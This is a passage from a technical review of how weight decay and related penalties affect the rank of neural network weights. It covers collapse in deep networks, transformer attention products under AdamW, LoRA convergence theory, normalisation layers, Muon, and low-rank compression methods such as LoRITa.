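The table compares the smallest sum of squared weights and features for the two solutions. Each class has one feature vector, and each target is 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. The number of matrices includes the feature matrix.

| Matrices | Collapse | Circle |
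|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 84.6 |
| 8 | 80 | 76.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 75.9 |
| 20 | 200 | 95.5 |

The circle needs large weights near the output, but each additional layer has only three singular values instead of ten. With eight or more matrices, it gives the same outputs as collapse with a lower penalty, so collapse can't be the global minimum at any penalty strength. The circle is only one simple alternative, and others may have a lower penalty than collapse with fewer matrices.

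Súkeník and colleagues found low-rank solutions in experiments with gradient descent, both in the model and on real data. But collapse is also common in practice. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extend the negative result to cross-entropy and prove that the number of non-negligible singular values at a global minimum stays below a fixed bound as depth increases. They also show that collapsed solutions are more prevalent in the loss landscape than other kinds of critical point, and argue that this is why training reaches them. If they are right, weight decay does have a low-rank bias, but that bias doesn't determine which solution training reaches.

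The conflict may also depend on the architecture. Rangamani and Unal cite a 2025 paper by Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli which shows that collapse is globally optimal in deep regularised ResNets and transformers. One plausible reason is that skip connections copy features without weights, so carrying a high-rank representation through many layers incurs no larger a weight penalty than carrying a low-rank one.

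### Regression networks

Rangamani and Unal looked for a similar collapse in networks that predict continuous quantities. For a target with t dimensions, they called a layer collapsed when almost all the variance of its features lay in t directions. They also checked that these directions matched the target and the main input directions of the next weight matrix, and that a linear map from the features predicted the target about as well as the whole network.

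Experiments found collapsed layers below the output in fully connected networks trained to imitate robot controllers, and in ResNets that predicted a person's age or a car's speed and steering angle. When the target had low rank, the features matched its true rank rather than its nominal dimension. In one dataset, the target consisted of four nearly identical runtime measurements of the same program, and the collapsed features had a stable rank of about one. In a synthetic task with ten outputs of rank two, the stable rank of the features also matched that of the target.

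Weight decay mattered especially for the weight matrices. A ResNet-18 trained on the driving data collapsed with λ = 0.005. With λ = 0.0005 or less, it still reached low training and test loss, but its weights did not align with the features and had a higher stable rank. This agrees with the argument about stationary points, since without weight decay nothing removes the parts of W that the features never use. Excessive weight decay on synthetic data still produced collapsed layers but made the predictions worse.

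These results are closer to Jacot's rank recovery than to the rank-one solutions expected at extreme depth. They are weaker evidence about exact rank, because small singular values barely affect either the share of variance or the stable rank.

### Convolutional networks

Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, derive predictions from a linear convolutional network and test them on nonlinear ones. A linear convolutional network treats each spatial frequency separately, so with C input channels and K outputs it has a K by C end-to-end matrix for each frequency. They prove that weight decay on L layers amounts to a Schatten-2/L penalty on each matrix, summed over all frequencies. For colour images and ten classes, each matrix is 10 by 3 and has at most three nonzero singular values, so most of the possible sparsity comes from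 using fewer frequencies.

If the training images contain little power at some frequency, the network needs large weights there to affect its output, and the penalty tends to remove those weights. Godfrey and colleagues therefore predicted that a network's sensitivity to each frequency would follow the power at that frequency in its training images, and that the match would be closer in deeper networks and with stronger weight decay.

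They confirmed these predictions for nonlinear networks trained on the image datasets CIFAR10 and ImageNette. They also trained on a version of CIFAR10 with the low frequencies filtered out, which helps to separate the effect of the data from a fixed preference of the architecture. The agreement is encouraging because the theory assumes filters as large as the image, whereas practical networks often use 3 by 3 filters. However, the experiments measured how the output responds to changes at each frequency, not the singular values of the weights. The results support the idea that weight decay makes deep networks ignore weak signals, but they don't show that it lowers the rank of any layer.

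## Does ordinary weight decay lower the rank of transformer weights?

A transformer's attention layers, which move information between tokens, multiply pairs of weight matrices with no activation function in between. Weight decay therefore penalises the nuclear norm of each product, as it does in a two-layer linear network.

### The two products in an attention head

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of one) as a vector of d numbers. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel. Each head has a query matrix W_Q, a key matrix W_K and a value matrix W_V, all k by d with k much smaller than d, and an output matrix P, which is d by k. To decide how much token y should take from token x, the head computes the score

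(W_K x)ᵀ(W_Q y) = xᵀ(W_KᵀW_Q)y.

A softmax turns the scores for y into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the token vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by PW_V and adds the result to y.

The query and key matrices therefore affect the loss only through W_KᵀW_Q, and the value and output matrices only through PW_V. Both products are d by d with rank at most k. The softmax makes no difference, because the identity for two factors holds for any loss, and Kobayashi and colleagues point out that it also holds whatever values the other weights take. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖·‖² on each of the four matrices, the smallest total penalty for given products is

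λ(‖W_KᵀW_Q‖⁎ + ‖PW_V‖⁎).

In some common designs, the loss does not depend on the query and key matrices through W_KᵀW_Q alone. Llama 2 and OLMo-2 rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position, so the scores involve W_KᵀRW_Q, with a different rotation R for each distance between tokens. OLMo-2 also normalises queries and keys before multiplying them, so doubling W_Q leaves the scores unchanged. Neither step applies to the value and output matrices, so the loss still depends only on their product.

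### Why the equivalence is only approximate under AdamW

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW converges when it uses all the data at every step, then under mild conditions on the learning rate and averaging constants it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the unpenalised loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. It does not converge to a minimum of a loss with a squared penalty. For λ = 0.1 the bound is 10, which is 500 times the standard deviation of the initial weights in Kobayashi and colleagues' language models. If no weight gets that large, the bound has no effect and AdamW converges to a stationary point of the unpenalised loss.

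Kobayashi and colleagues reach a different conclusion by keeping the small constant ε in Adam's denominator, which Xie and Li leave out. At a fixed point, each weight w with gradient g then satisfies

λw = −g/(|g| + ε).

If λ|w| is far below 1, this is approximately g = −ελw, which is the stationary point condition for a squared penalty of strength ελ. The nuclear norm result then applies, but with λ = 0.1 and the usual ε = 10⁻⁸, the penalty's strength is only 10⁻⁹, which is too weak to explain a visible loss of rank.

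In real training, noise from small batches keeps AdamW's running average of the squared gradient, v̂, well above zero. Where the gradient and decay steps cancel on average, the mean gradient is about −λ√v̂ w, so weight decay penalises each weight with strength roughly λ√v̂. If √v̂ were a fixed constant c across all entries of W_K and W_Q, the penalty on their product would be cλ times its nuclear norm. In practice √v̂ varies between entries, so experiments are needed to show how closely AdamW follows the nuclear norm.

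### Experiments on small transformers

Kobayashi and colleagues first trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on a memory task. The model sees 20 pairs of tokens, then the first token of one pair again, and must predict its partner. They used AdamW, randomised 5% of the labels, and varied the weight decay on the attention layers while keeping it at 0.1 elsewhere. With stronger decay, the products had lower pseudo-rank (the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum), and the imbalance between the factors shrank faster, as it does in the balancing theorems for gradient flow.

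They then trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text dataset. These models had 12 layers with 12 heads each, and an inner width k of 64. The pseudo-rank of both products fell as attention decay increased, and even a decay of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 24 hours showed the same pattern.

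The effect on the language models' quality was small and not monotonic. The table gives some of the results as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.03.

| Feed-forward decay | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
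| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

An attention decay of 0.1 gave the lowest perplexity at all five feed-forward decay settings tested. With feed-forward decay at 0.25, it improved perplexity by about 1% over no attention decay, and raising it to 0.25 lost about half of that gain. Low-rank attention can damage language models, according to the paper's abstract, but the damage here is slight.

Increasing weight decay in the feed-forward layers from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity by about 0.4, several times the effect of weight decay in the attention layers. Feed-forward layers have an activation function between their matrices, so a nuclear norm penalty on the matrices' product can't explain that gain. Weight decay evidently helps in other ways too, and some of its small benefit in the attention layers may be unrelated to rank.

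### What the weights of Llama 2 show

Retraining a large model without weight decay would have been expensive, so Kobayashi and colleagues examined the released weights of Llama 2 7B. If the factors were balanced, W_QW_Qᵀ would equal W_KW_Kᵀ and corresponding rows of W_Q and W_K would have equal lengths, which they nearly did. In all heads and layers, the average squared Frobenius norm of the factors was also almost the same as the nuclear norm of their product. The researchers found similar results in a pretrained vision transformer, and took both results as signs that weight decay had regularised the rank.

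This is weak evidence, because untrained weights look much the same. In Llama 2 7B, each head's query and key matrices are 128 by 4,096. If their entries are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, the rows are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so the factors are almost balanced. By a short calculation, the nuclear norm of the product is less than 1% below the average squared Frobenius norm of the factors. The product still has the full rank of 128, with fairly similar singular values. The measurements on Llama 2 confirm that its weight decay penalty is close to a nuclear norm penalty, but they don't show that the penalty lowered the rank.

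### Larger models and stronger decay

Han and colleagues trained Llama-2-style models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion. Most runs used 20 tokens per parameter, and some OLMo-2 runs used 140. In the 20-token OLMo-2 runs, higher weight decay again gave lower pseudo-rank, but at the usual value of 0.1 both attention products were close to full rank, which here is the inner width of a head (128), not the model's width (2,048). A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the pseudo-rank of W_KᵀW_Q but left PW_V nearly full rank. In the Llama-style models, the pseudo-rank of PW_V hardly changed up to a decay of 1.0. At higher values it collapsed, and performance dropped sharply.

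The two studies agree on the direction of the effect but appear to disagree about what λ = 0.1 does. Han and colleagues took their definition of pseudo-rank from the earlier paper, so the rank measure doesn't explain the disagreement. The models differ in size by a factor of at least four, and the same λ also produces very different amounts of decay in the two studies.

A run's accumulated decay, S, is the sum of λ times the learning rate over all its steps. Decay alone would multiply a weight by e^(−S) over the run. The table gives estimates of S based on the published batch sizes, token counts and learning rate schedules.

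| Model | Tokens per parameter | Peak learning rate | Steps | S at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile model, 125M | 80 | 0.001 | 103,000 | 5.6 |
| Llama-style, 0.5B | 20 | 0.00025 | 9,500 | 0.13 |
| Llama-style, 4B | 20 | 0.00015 | 38,000 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-2 | 20 | 0.0004 | 14,300 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-2 | 140 | 0.0004 | 100,000 | about 3.5 |

At λ = 0.1, decay alone would reduce the initial weights of the Pile model to 0.4% of their size, but would reduce those of the shorter OLMo-2 run only to 73%. Raising λ to 1.0 in that run gives S = 3.1, much closer to the Pile model, and at that setting the query-key rank halved. So the same λ can lower the rank in one study and not in the other without the results conflicting. The longer OLMo-2 run is also consistent with this explanation, because at λ = 0.1 its attention products generally had lower rank than those of the shorter run.

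Accumulated decay can't be the whole explanation, though, because the released OLMo-2 1B model trained on about 144 times as much data as the shorter run and its attention products are still nearly full rank. Han and colleagues suspect the learning rate schedule. The released model and the shorter run used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually, while the 140-token run held it constant for most of training. But the Pile models also used a cosine schedule and lost rank, so the schedule alone doesn't explain the results either.

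The difference between the two products is also puzzling. The theory fits PW_V exactly apart from the choice of optimiser, while rotations and normalisation complicate it for W_KᵀW_Q, yet only PW_V kept its rank. Nearly all the directions in PW_V may reduce the loss by enough to outweigh the penalty. Alternatively, OLMo-2's normalisation and AdamW's rescaling may affect the query-key rank in some way that the nuclear norm doesn't capture. Neither study tests these explanations.

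Single weight matrices may also lose rank under weight decay. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that effective rank falls as decay increases in several kinds of network, and that the weights collapse completely when decay is too strong. Decay alone can't lower the rank of a single matrix, so this effect must depend on the gradient, which rebuilds some directions and not others. The paper suggests that language models may be unable to reach a low-rank solution because they have to memorise rare words. To affect single matrices more directly, Andriianov and colleagues replace ordinary weight decay with a nuclear norm penalty.

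### Does lower rank make a model easier to fine-tune?

Han and colleagues mainly wanted to know how weight decay during pretraining affects later fine-tuning. They tested this on twelve tasks, including reasoning, commonsense questions and safety. Models pretrained with more decay than the usual 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning, as long as the decay hadn't ruined pretraining. On the reasoning tasks, the best value they tried was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for those trained on 140.

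The pretraining weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning did not always give the lowest pretraining loss. In the longer OLMo-2 runs, the validation loss was 2.609 with a decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, yet both models with higher decay did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The advantage of high pretraining decay persisted across different pretraining learning rates, and across different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays during fine-tuning.

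Han and colleagues conjecture that a lower query-key rank keeps the model from fitting noise in its pretraining data. But higher decay also made sentiment and topic easier to predict from the model's representations with a linear classifier, narrowed the gap between training and validation loss, and made the weights smaller. Any of these could help with fine-tuning. The comparison shows that weight decay improves fine-tuning, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanisms is only correlational. Isolating the effect of rank would require changing it while holding the other properties fixed, which they consider difficult.

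### Weight decay on LoRA adapters

The correction that LoRA adds to a pretrained matrix W₀ is also a product of two matrices, X = ABᵀ, where A and B have r columns. Weight decay on A and B therefore gives the same minimum as

loss(W₀ + X) + λ‖X‖⁎ subject to rank(X) ≤ r.

Unlike the query and key matrices, LoRA's factors start far from balanced, because A is initialised at random and B at zero. The weight decay penalty is therefore positive at the start, while the nuclear norm of X is zero. Fine-tuning may also be too short to balance the factors. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.0002 and λ = 0.1, the imbalance would fall by only a third in 10,000 steps. The nuclear norm may therefore not describe a typical run, even if it describes the minimum of the LoRA objective.

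Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, analyse fine-tuning when the network's outputs depend approximately linearly on X. With N training examples and K outputs per example, they prove that if the nuclear norm problem without a rank limit has a global minimiser, it has one whose rank r satisfies

r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN.

The proof rewrites X as a block of a larger positive semidefinite matrix Z. If Z has rank r, one can vary it in r(r + 1)/2 independent ways without leaving its range. If r(r + 1)/2 exceeds KN, some variation changes none of the KN outputs. The penalty is linear along this variation, so at a minimum it must be constant, because otherwise a small move in one direction would reduce it. One can then move along the variation until an eigenvalue of Z reaches zero, which lowers the rank without changing the objective.

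The second result is that if the LoRA rank satisfies r(r + 1)/2 > KN, then after adding almost any small random quadratic penalty, every point with zero gradient and no downward curvature is a global minimum. For two-class tasks with 32 examples, a rank of 11 is enough. When Jang and colleagues trained linearised versions of pretrained models, runs with different LoRA ranks reached the same training loss, though lower ranks took longer.

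The condition is harder to meet with more data. With a LoRA rank of 16, it holds for at most 67 two-class examples, and 10,000 examples would need a rank of 200. The two theorems show that a solution of limited rank exists and that training can find a global minimum. Both hold even without weight decay (λ = 0), so they don't show that weight decay lowers the rank.

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, drop the linear approximation. They assume that the nuclear norm problem has a global minimiser X* of rank r*, no higher than the LoRA rank r. They also assume that, for matrices of rank at most r near X*, the unpenalised loss curves upwards at a rate of at least α > 0, in a certain averaged sense, and at most β in low-rank directions. Now take any point near X* with zero gradient and no downward curvature. If 2α > β, it is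 a global minimum. Otherwise it may be a spurious solution, but then X has full rank r and its singular values satisfy

σᵣ ≥ (2α/β) σᵣ*,

where σᵣ* is the r*-th singular value of X. When r > r*, such a solution is also far from X*. Kim and colleagues describe this as failing "loudly", because one can recognise it by its high rank and large norm.

How easy the failure is to notice depends on β/α, which they estimated by random sampling while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to classify sentiment. At a LoRA rank of 8, the ratio was about 8, so the smallest of a spurious solution's eight singular values must be at least a quarter of σᵣ*. At rank 32, the ratio was 321, which lowers the bound to 0.6% of σᵣ*, and a singular value that small would be easy to miss. At rank 64, the estimate of α was negative, so the theorem doesn't apply.

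The link between weight decay and low rank depends on the assumption that the minimiser X* has low rank. To measure its rank, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the full query and value matrices with an explicit nuclear norm penalty. On the sentiment task, the highest rank among the corrections fell from 749 without a penalty to 107 at λ = 0.001, 5 at λ = 0.005 and 1 at λ = 0.1. For a vision transformer on the image dataset CIFAR100, it fell from 752 to 12 at λ = 0.001 and 1 at λ = 0.005. These results support the assumption once λ is large enough. But these values of λ don't apply to AdamW, because its decay isn't a penalty of fixed strength.

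Kim and colleagues also argue that ordinary LoRA training is likely to avoid spurious solutions because it starts at X = 0. The global minimiser can't be too far away, since its penalty can't exceed the loss of the pretrained model, which gives

‖X*‖⁎ ≤ loss(W₀)/λ.

The bound can be loose. For a two-class task on which the pretrained model performs at chance, the loss is 0.69, so at λ = 0.01 the bound is 69. α and β were estimated only within a Frobenius distance of 5 from X*.

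Their experiments give more direct support. On the sentiment task with λ = 0.01 and a LoRA rank of 8, training from the usual zero correction reached a low-rank solution with a small norm. Training from a large random correction reached a solution with high rank, a large norm and poor test accuracy. Smaller random corrections didn't lead to spurious solutions.

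## When can the penalty fall while the rank stays the same?

A Schatten penalty depends on the scale of a matrix as well as its rank. Dividing a matrix W by 10 leaves its rank unchanged but divides its nuclear norm by 10 and its Schatten-q penalty by 10^q. Normally this also changes the network's outputs, so the loss limits how far the weights can shrink. But in many networks the scale of some weight matrices has no effect on the outputs, so their penalty can fall almost to zero while they keep full rank.

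### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, takes the weighted sum that each unit computes, subtracts its mean over the current batch of data and divides by its standard deviation. Dividing W by 10 divides the weighted sums, their means and their standard deviations by 10, so the normalised values stay the same. (A tiny constant in the denominator breaks this invariance once W is very small.)

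van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concludes that weight decay on such a layer does not make the learned function any simpler. In fact, the penalised objective has no minimum, because shrinking W always lowers the penalty without changing the loss. This holds for every Schatten penalty, so the earlier results about minimisers don't apply to these layers.

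Weight decay still affects training through the effective learning rate. If the loss doesn't depend on the size of W, its gradient G is perpendicular to W, and dividing W by 10 makes G ten times larger. A gradient step with learning rate γ turns W through an angle of about γ‖G‖/‖W‖, so this angle becomes 100 times larger. Van Laarhoven therefore defines the effective learning rate as γ/‖W‖² for gradient descent, and as γ/‖W‖ for Adam, which corrects for the size of the gradient.

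Because G is perpendicular to W, each gradient step adds γ²‖G‖² to ‖W‖². Without weight decay, W keeps growing and turns more and more slowly. With weight decay, each step also removes about 2γλ‖W‖², and the norm settles where the two amounts are equal. W then turns by about √(2γλ) radians per step, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. (van Laarhoven prints the effective rate as √(γ/λ), but the paper's own formulas give √(γλ). The experiments agree with the latter, since the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ.)

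In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation on a 32-layer ResNet. Weight decay raised the network's accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 77.7%. They then trained the network without weight decay, but after every epoch rescaled each normalised layer to the norm it had in the run with weight decay. This recovered almost all of the improvement. Adding weight decay to the last layer, the only one without normalisation, recovered the rest.

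### Factorised layers with normalisation

The same argument applies when W is a product ABᵀ. Each decay step multiplies both factors by 1 − γλ, so it multiplies every singular value of W by (1 − γλ)². In an ordinary factorised layer, gradient updates have to restore each singular value after it shrinks, and those that reduce the loss too little decay to zero. In a normalised layer, the output doesn't depend on the overall scale of W, so the updates don't have to reverse the shrinkage. With plain gradient descent, weight decay on the factors is then equivalent to a different learning rate schedule.

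Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, found that the weight decay penalty on the factors of a ResNet-20 stayed very close to the nuclear norm of their products throughout training. They took this as evidence that weight decay penalises the nuclear norm. But batch normalisation follows the factorised layers, so the penalty can match the nuclear norm without favouring low rank.

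They also tried Frobenius decay, which penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the product instead of the factors. When they trained without any decay but rescaled the factors to match the norms from the Frobenius decay run, training loss and test accuracy closely followed that run. Most of the benefit of Frobenius decay therefore seems to come from its effect on scale.

In OLMo-2, which normalises queries and keys, stronger weight decay may also have lowered the query-key rank through the effective learning rate.

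### Separating scale from shape

An explicit nuclear norm penalty on W is different, because it changes the relative sizes of the singular values even in a normalised layer. Its gradient is the polar factor of W, which has singular values all equal to 1. We can split the polar factor into a multiple of W and a remainder R perpendicular to W:

polar factor = (‖W‖⁎/‖W‖²) W + R.

A step against the first part only rescales W. A step against R shrinks the singular values below

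τ = ‖W‖²/‖W‖⁎

and increases those above it. For singular values 3, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4, τ is 2.09, so R favours the largest at the expense of the other three. The rescaling part makes up 63% of the squared length of the gradient here, about 72% for a large square matrix of independent Gaussian entries, and all of it when the singular values are equal.

Rescaling also weakens the effect of R. Dividing W by 10 makes the gradient of the loss ten times larger but leaves the polar factor unchanged. The penalty's effect on the spectrum's shape is then ten times weaker relative to the loss, so λ alone doesn't determine how strongly the penalty favours low rank. One remedy is to reset W to a fixed Frobenius norm after every step, which leaves only the effect of R. To measure that effect in an ordinary run, one could compare that run with an unpenalised run rescaled to the same norms, as Zhang and colleagues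 did for weight decay.

### Moving scale between ReLU layers

Networks without normalisation allow a similar rescaling. As in the earlier ReLU examples, dividing W by 10 and multiplying V by 10 leaves V[Wx]₊ and both ranks unchanged. Repeating this can bring a penalty on W alone towards zero too.

Penalising both matrices prevents this. Dividing W by c and multiplying V by c changes the sum of their nuclear norms to

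‖W‖⁎/c + c‖V‖⁎,

which is never less than 2√(‖W‖⁎‖V‖⁎). If the norms are 8 and 2, rescaling can reduce their sum from 10 to 8 by making both equal to 4, but no further. With L layers, the minimum under such rescaling is L times the geometric mean of the nuclear norms. Shrinking the outputs would still lower it, but that changes the function, so the loss can resist.

Even when every layer is penalised, the penalty can fall without a change in rank if all the hidden layers are normalised, because their weights can all shrink at once. Batch normalisation usually includes a trainable scale factor for each unit, but van Laarhoven notes that in ReLU networks the next normalisation cancels the effect of these factors too, so only those in the last layer still matter.

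### The Hoyer measure and stable rank

A measure that ignores overall scale, such as the Hoyer measure (the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm), avoids these problems. *Learning Low-rank Deep Neural Networks via Singular Vector Orthogonality Regularization* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) adopted it because the nuclear norm shrinks all the singular values together. Some values close to zero may then still account for a large share of the squared Frobenius norm, and removing them can damage the network.

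*SLORR* (González-Martínez and Liu, 2026) uses the square of this ratio, which lies between 1 and the rank. The table compares the squared ratio with the nuclear norm and the stable rank.

| Singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm | Squared Hoyer ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.64 | 1.03 |
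| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The nuclear norm is lowest for the second matrix, which has full rank. The squared Hoyer ratio and the stable rank are lowest for the rank-one matrix.

The gradient of the squared Hoyer ratio is R multiplied by a positive scalar. González-Martínez and Liu prove that a small enough step against this gradient increases the singular values above τ and decreases those below it. If all the singular values are equal, the gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect. Because the gradient is perpendicular to W, finite steps tend to increase the norm of W. González-Martínez and Liu also report that excessive regularisation can make training unstable, particularly with the Hoyer penalty.

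The squared Hoyer ratio and the stable rank are not convex. Both equal 1 at diag(1, 0) and at diag(0, 1), but 2 at the midpoint of these matrices.

The Hoyer penalty also has no fixed threshold. Suppose we minimise

‖M − X‖² + λ‖X‖⁎²/‖X‖².

Setting the derivatives to zero shows that a singular value s of M becomes

x = (s − a)/(1 − a²/λ), with a = λ‖X‖⁎/‖X‖²,

if s is above a, and zero otherwise. The threshold a depends on the whole solution, so we can't treat the singular values separately. For M with singular values 3, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 and λ = 1, the threshold is 0.41 and the solution has singular values 3.12, 0.95, 0.35 and 0. If the largest singular value of M were 30 instead of 3, the threshold would be only 0.04 and all four would remain nonzero. With the nuclear norm, the threshold would be 0.5 in both cases.

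A stable rank penalty doesn't set small singular values to zero. For fixed σ₁, it is the sum of the squared singular values divided by σ₁², so its slope with respect to each smaller singular value is proportional to that value and approaches zero as the value does. The penalty therefore shrinks all the smaller singular values by the same factor, as weight decay would.

Even scale-free measures can fall while the rank stays the same. Batch normalisation treats each unit separately, so we can rescale a single row of W without changing the network's outputs. Multiplying the second row of the 2 by 2 identity by 0.01 leaves the rank at 2 but lowers the squared Hoyer ratio from 2 to 1.02. Removing the smaller singular value would then delete the second unit's signal, which batch normalisation would have restored to full strength. Dividing each row by the standard deviation of its unit before measuring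 the matrix avoids this problem. Layer normalisation, which is more common in transformers, allows only the whole matrix to be rescaled.

### Penalising the largest singular value

Some methods control only the spectral norm, usually to keep a network stable, because the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much a small change in a ReLU network's input can alter its output. Yoshida and Miyato trained an image classifier in several ways and plotted the singular values of one weight matrix. Weight decay made the singular values smaller but kept their skewed distribution, while the spectral norm penalty made them nearly equal. This matches the earlier calculation for a single matrix.

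Muon, an optimiser for large language models, limits the spectral norm indirectly. It keeps a running average of the gradient, as other optimisers do, and replaces that average with its polar factor P. The update is

W ← (1 − γλ)W − γP.

All the nonzero singular values of P equal 1, so the spectral norm of W after a step is at most (1 − γλ)σ₁ + γ, where σ₁ is the spectral norm before the step. If σ₁ is above 1/λ, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − γλ. Once σ₁ is at most 1/λ, it stays at or below 1/λ.

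Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with weight decay λ converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimising the unpenalised loss subject to σ₁ ≤ 1/λ. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, suitably decreasing learning rates and vanishing gradient noise. When they trained image and language models of up to 300 million parameters with λ = 2 and λ = 4, the singular values stayed below the predicted limits of 0.5 and 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the limit would be 10.

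Like the spectral norm penalty on a single matrix, this limit reduces only the largest singular values, so it does not favour low rank. In a normalised layer it does not restrict the function either, since W can be scaled down to satisfy the limit without changing the layer's output. The nuclear norm appears in the proof because P is the gradient of the nuclear norm of the averaged gradient. A nuclear norm penalty on the weights would instead subtract the polar factor of W, which is generally a different matrix from P.

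Muon's updates may affect rank more than its spectral norm limit does. *LionMuon* (2026) restates the update as a step of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm that moves W a fraction γλ of the way towards −P/λ. All the nonzero singular values of −P/λ equal 1/λ, so W's spectrum might be flatter than with Adam.

Experiments mostly agree. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found more even singular values with Muon throughout training, averaged over ten random seeds. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports higher stable rank in the query, key and value matrices. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) reports higher stable and effective rank in most layers of three networks that classify 3D shapes.

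*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) argues that Muon's bias is the opposite of nuclear norm minimisation. In the paper's experiments on small language models, the stable rank collapsed with AdamW but not with Muon. In a small vision transformer, it collapsed with neither optimiser. An AI system wrote almost all of the paper.

A flat update doesn't guarantee flat weights, though, because updates in some directions can add up over many steps while others cancel. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *NuMuon*, tracked a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and found that its stable rank under Muon was far below the maximum. In the feed-forward layers, it was still somewhat higher than under AdamW. They found similarly low values in two much larger models trained with Muon. Some of the gap from the maximum is present before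 training, since a large square matrix of independent Gaussian entries has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width.

Changing the update can lower the rank further. Dolatabadi and colleagues kept only the top singular directions of each update, which reduced the stable rank of the trained weights. Muon sets all the singular values of the update to 1. *Muon^p* (2026) raised them to a fractional power instead, and the effective rank fell much faster than with Muon.

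## How are rank penalties applied to large networks, and how much compression do they give?

Training with a rank penalty leaves each weight matrix with a few large singular values and many small ones. Truncation then compresses the network by discarding the small ones and storing the rest as two thin factors, which takes one singular value decomposition per matrix. Training with a nuclear norm penalty can take many more, because the penalty's gradient is the polar factor, and the obvious way to compute it is to decompose every matrix again at every step.

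A textbook algorithm needs about 20n³ operations to decompose an n by n matrix. That is a small share of the arithmetic in a training step, but the algorithm runs slowly on GPUs because it performs many small operations in sequence, and GPUs are fast mainly at large matrix multiplications. When González-Martínez and Liu trained ViT-L/16, a vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, decomposing its matrices only once every five steps tripled the training time.

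There are two ways to avoid frequent singular value decompositions. One is to replace each weight matrix with a product of factors and apply an easily computed penalty to the factors, which controls the singular values of the product. The other is to keep the full matrix and either decompose it rarely or approximate its polar factor without a decomposition.

### Adding factors and merging them later

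LoRITa (low-rank induced training), which Alkhouri, Zhang and Wang (2024) introduced in *Structure-Preserving Network Compression Via Low-Rank Induced Training Through Linear Layers Composition*, is the most direct use of the factorisation identity. It works as follows:

1. Replace each m by n weight matrix with a product of N matrices, the first m by n and the others n by n.
2. Train all of them with Adam and weight decay.
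3. Multiply them together, which restores the network's original shape.
4. Truncate the product.

The factors are full-size, so they don't limit the rank in advance. Two factors give a nuclear norm penalty on the product, and three give a Schatten penalty with q = 2/3. With N factors, a square layer has N times as many trainable weights as before. Alkhouri and colleagues found that three factors were usually enough.

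They also show that a ReLU network needs only one penalty strength for all its layers, because rescaling the layers can make up for any differences in strength between them.

Some layers tolerate truncation better than others, so one has to choose how much to truncate each layer. Global truncation divides the singular values of each matrix by the largest of them, ranks the results from all the matrices together and removes the smallest. Alkhouri and colleagues applied it to VGG13, a convolutional network, after training on the image dataset CIFAR-100. Before truncation, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 67.8% and the LoRITa network with two factors had 68.6%. Keeping 20% of the singular values lowered the accuracy of the ordinary network by about 60 percentage points and that of the LoRITa network by about 5.

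Keeping 20% of a matrix's singular values leaves more than 20% of its weights, because the result is stored as two thin factors. For a square matrix, the factors together have 40% as many weights as the original. For a 3 by 3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels, reshaped into a 4,608 by 512 matrix, they have 22% as many.

The advantage was much smaller on an easier problem, recognising handwritten digits. A ten-layer fully connected network could keep its accuracy with only about 22% of its singular values, or 15% with three factors per layer.

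### When the rank is already fixed

In their compression experiments, Khodak and colleagues chose the rank before training by making the factors thin. Such a network is small from the start, so there is less reason to push its rank down further. But weight decay on the factors U and V still acts as a nuclear norm penalty on the product UVᵀ. Frobenius decay replaces it with

(λ/2)‖UVᵀ‖²,

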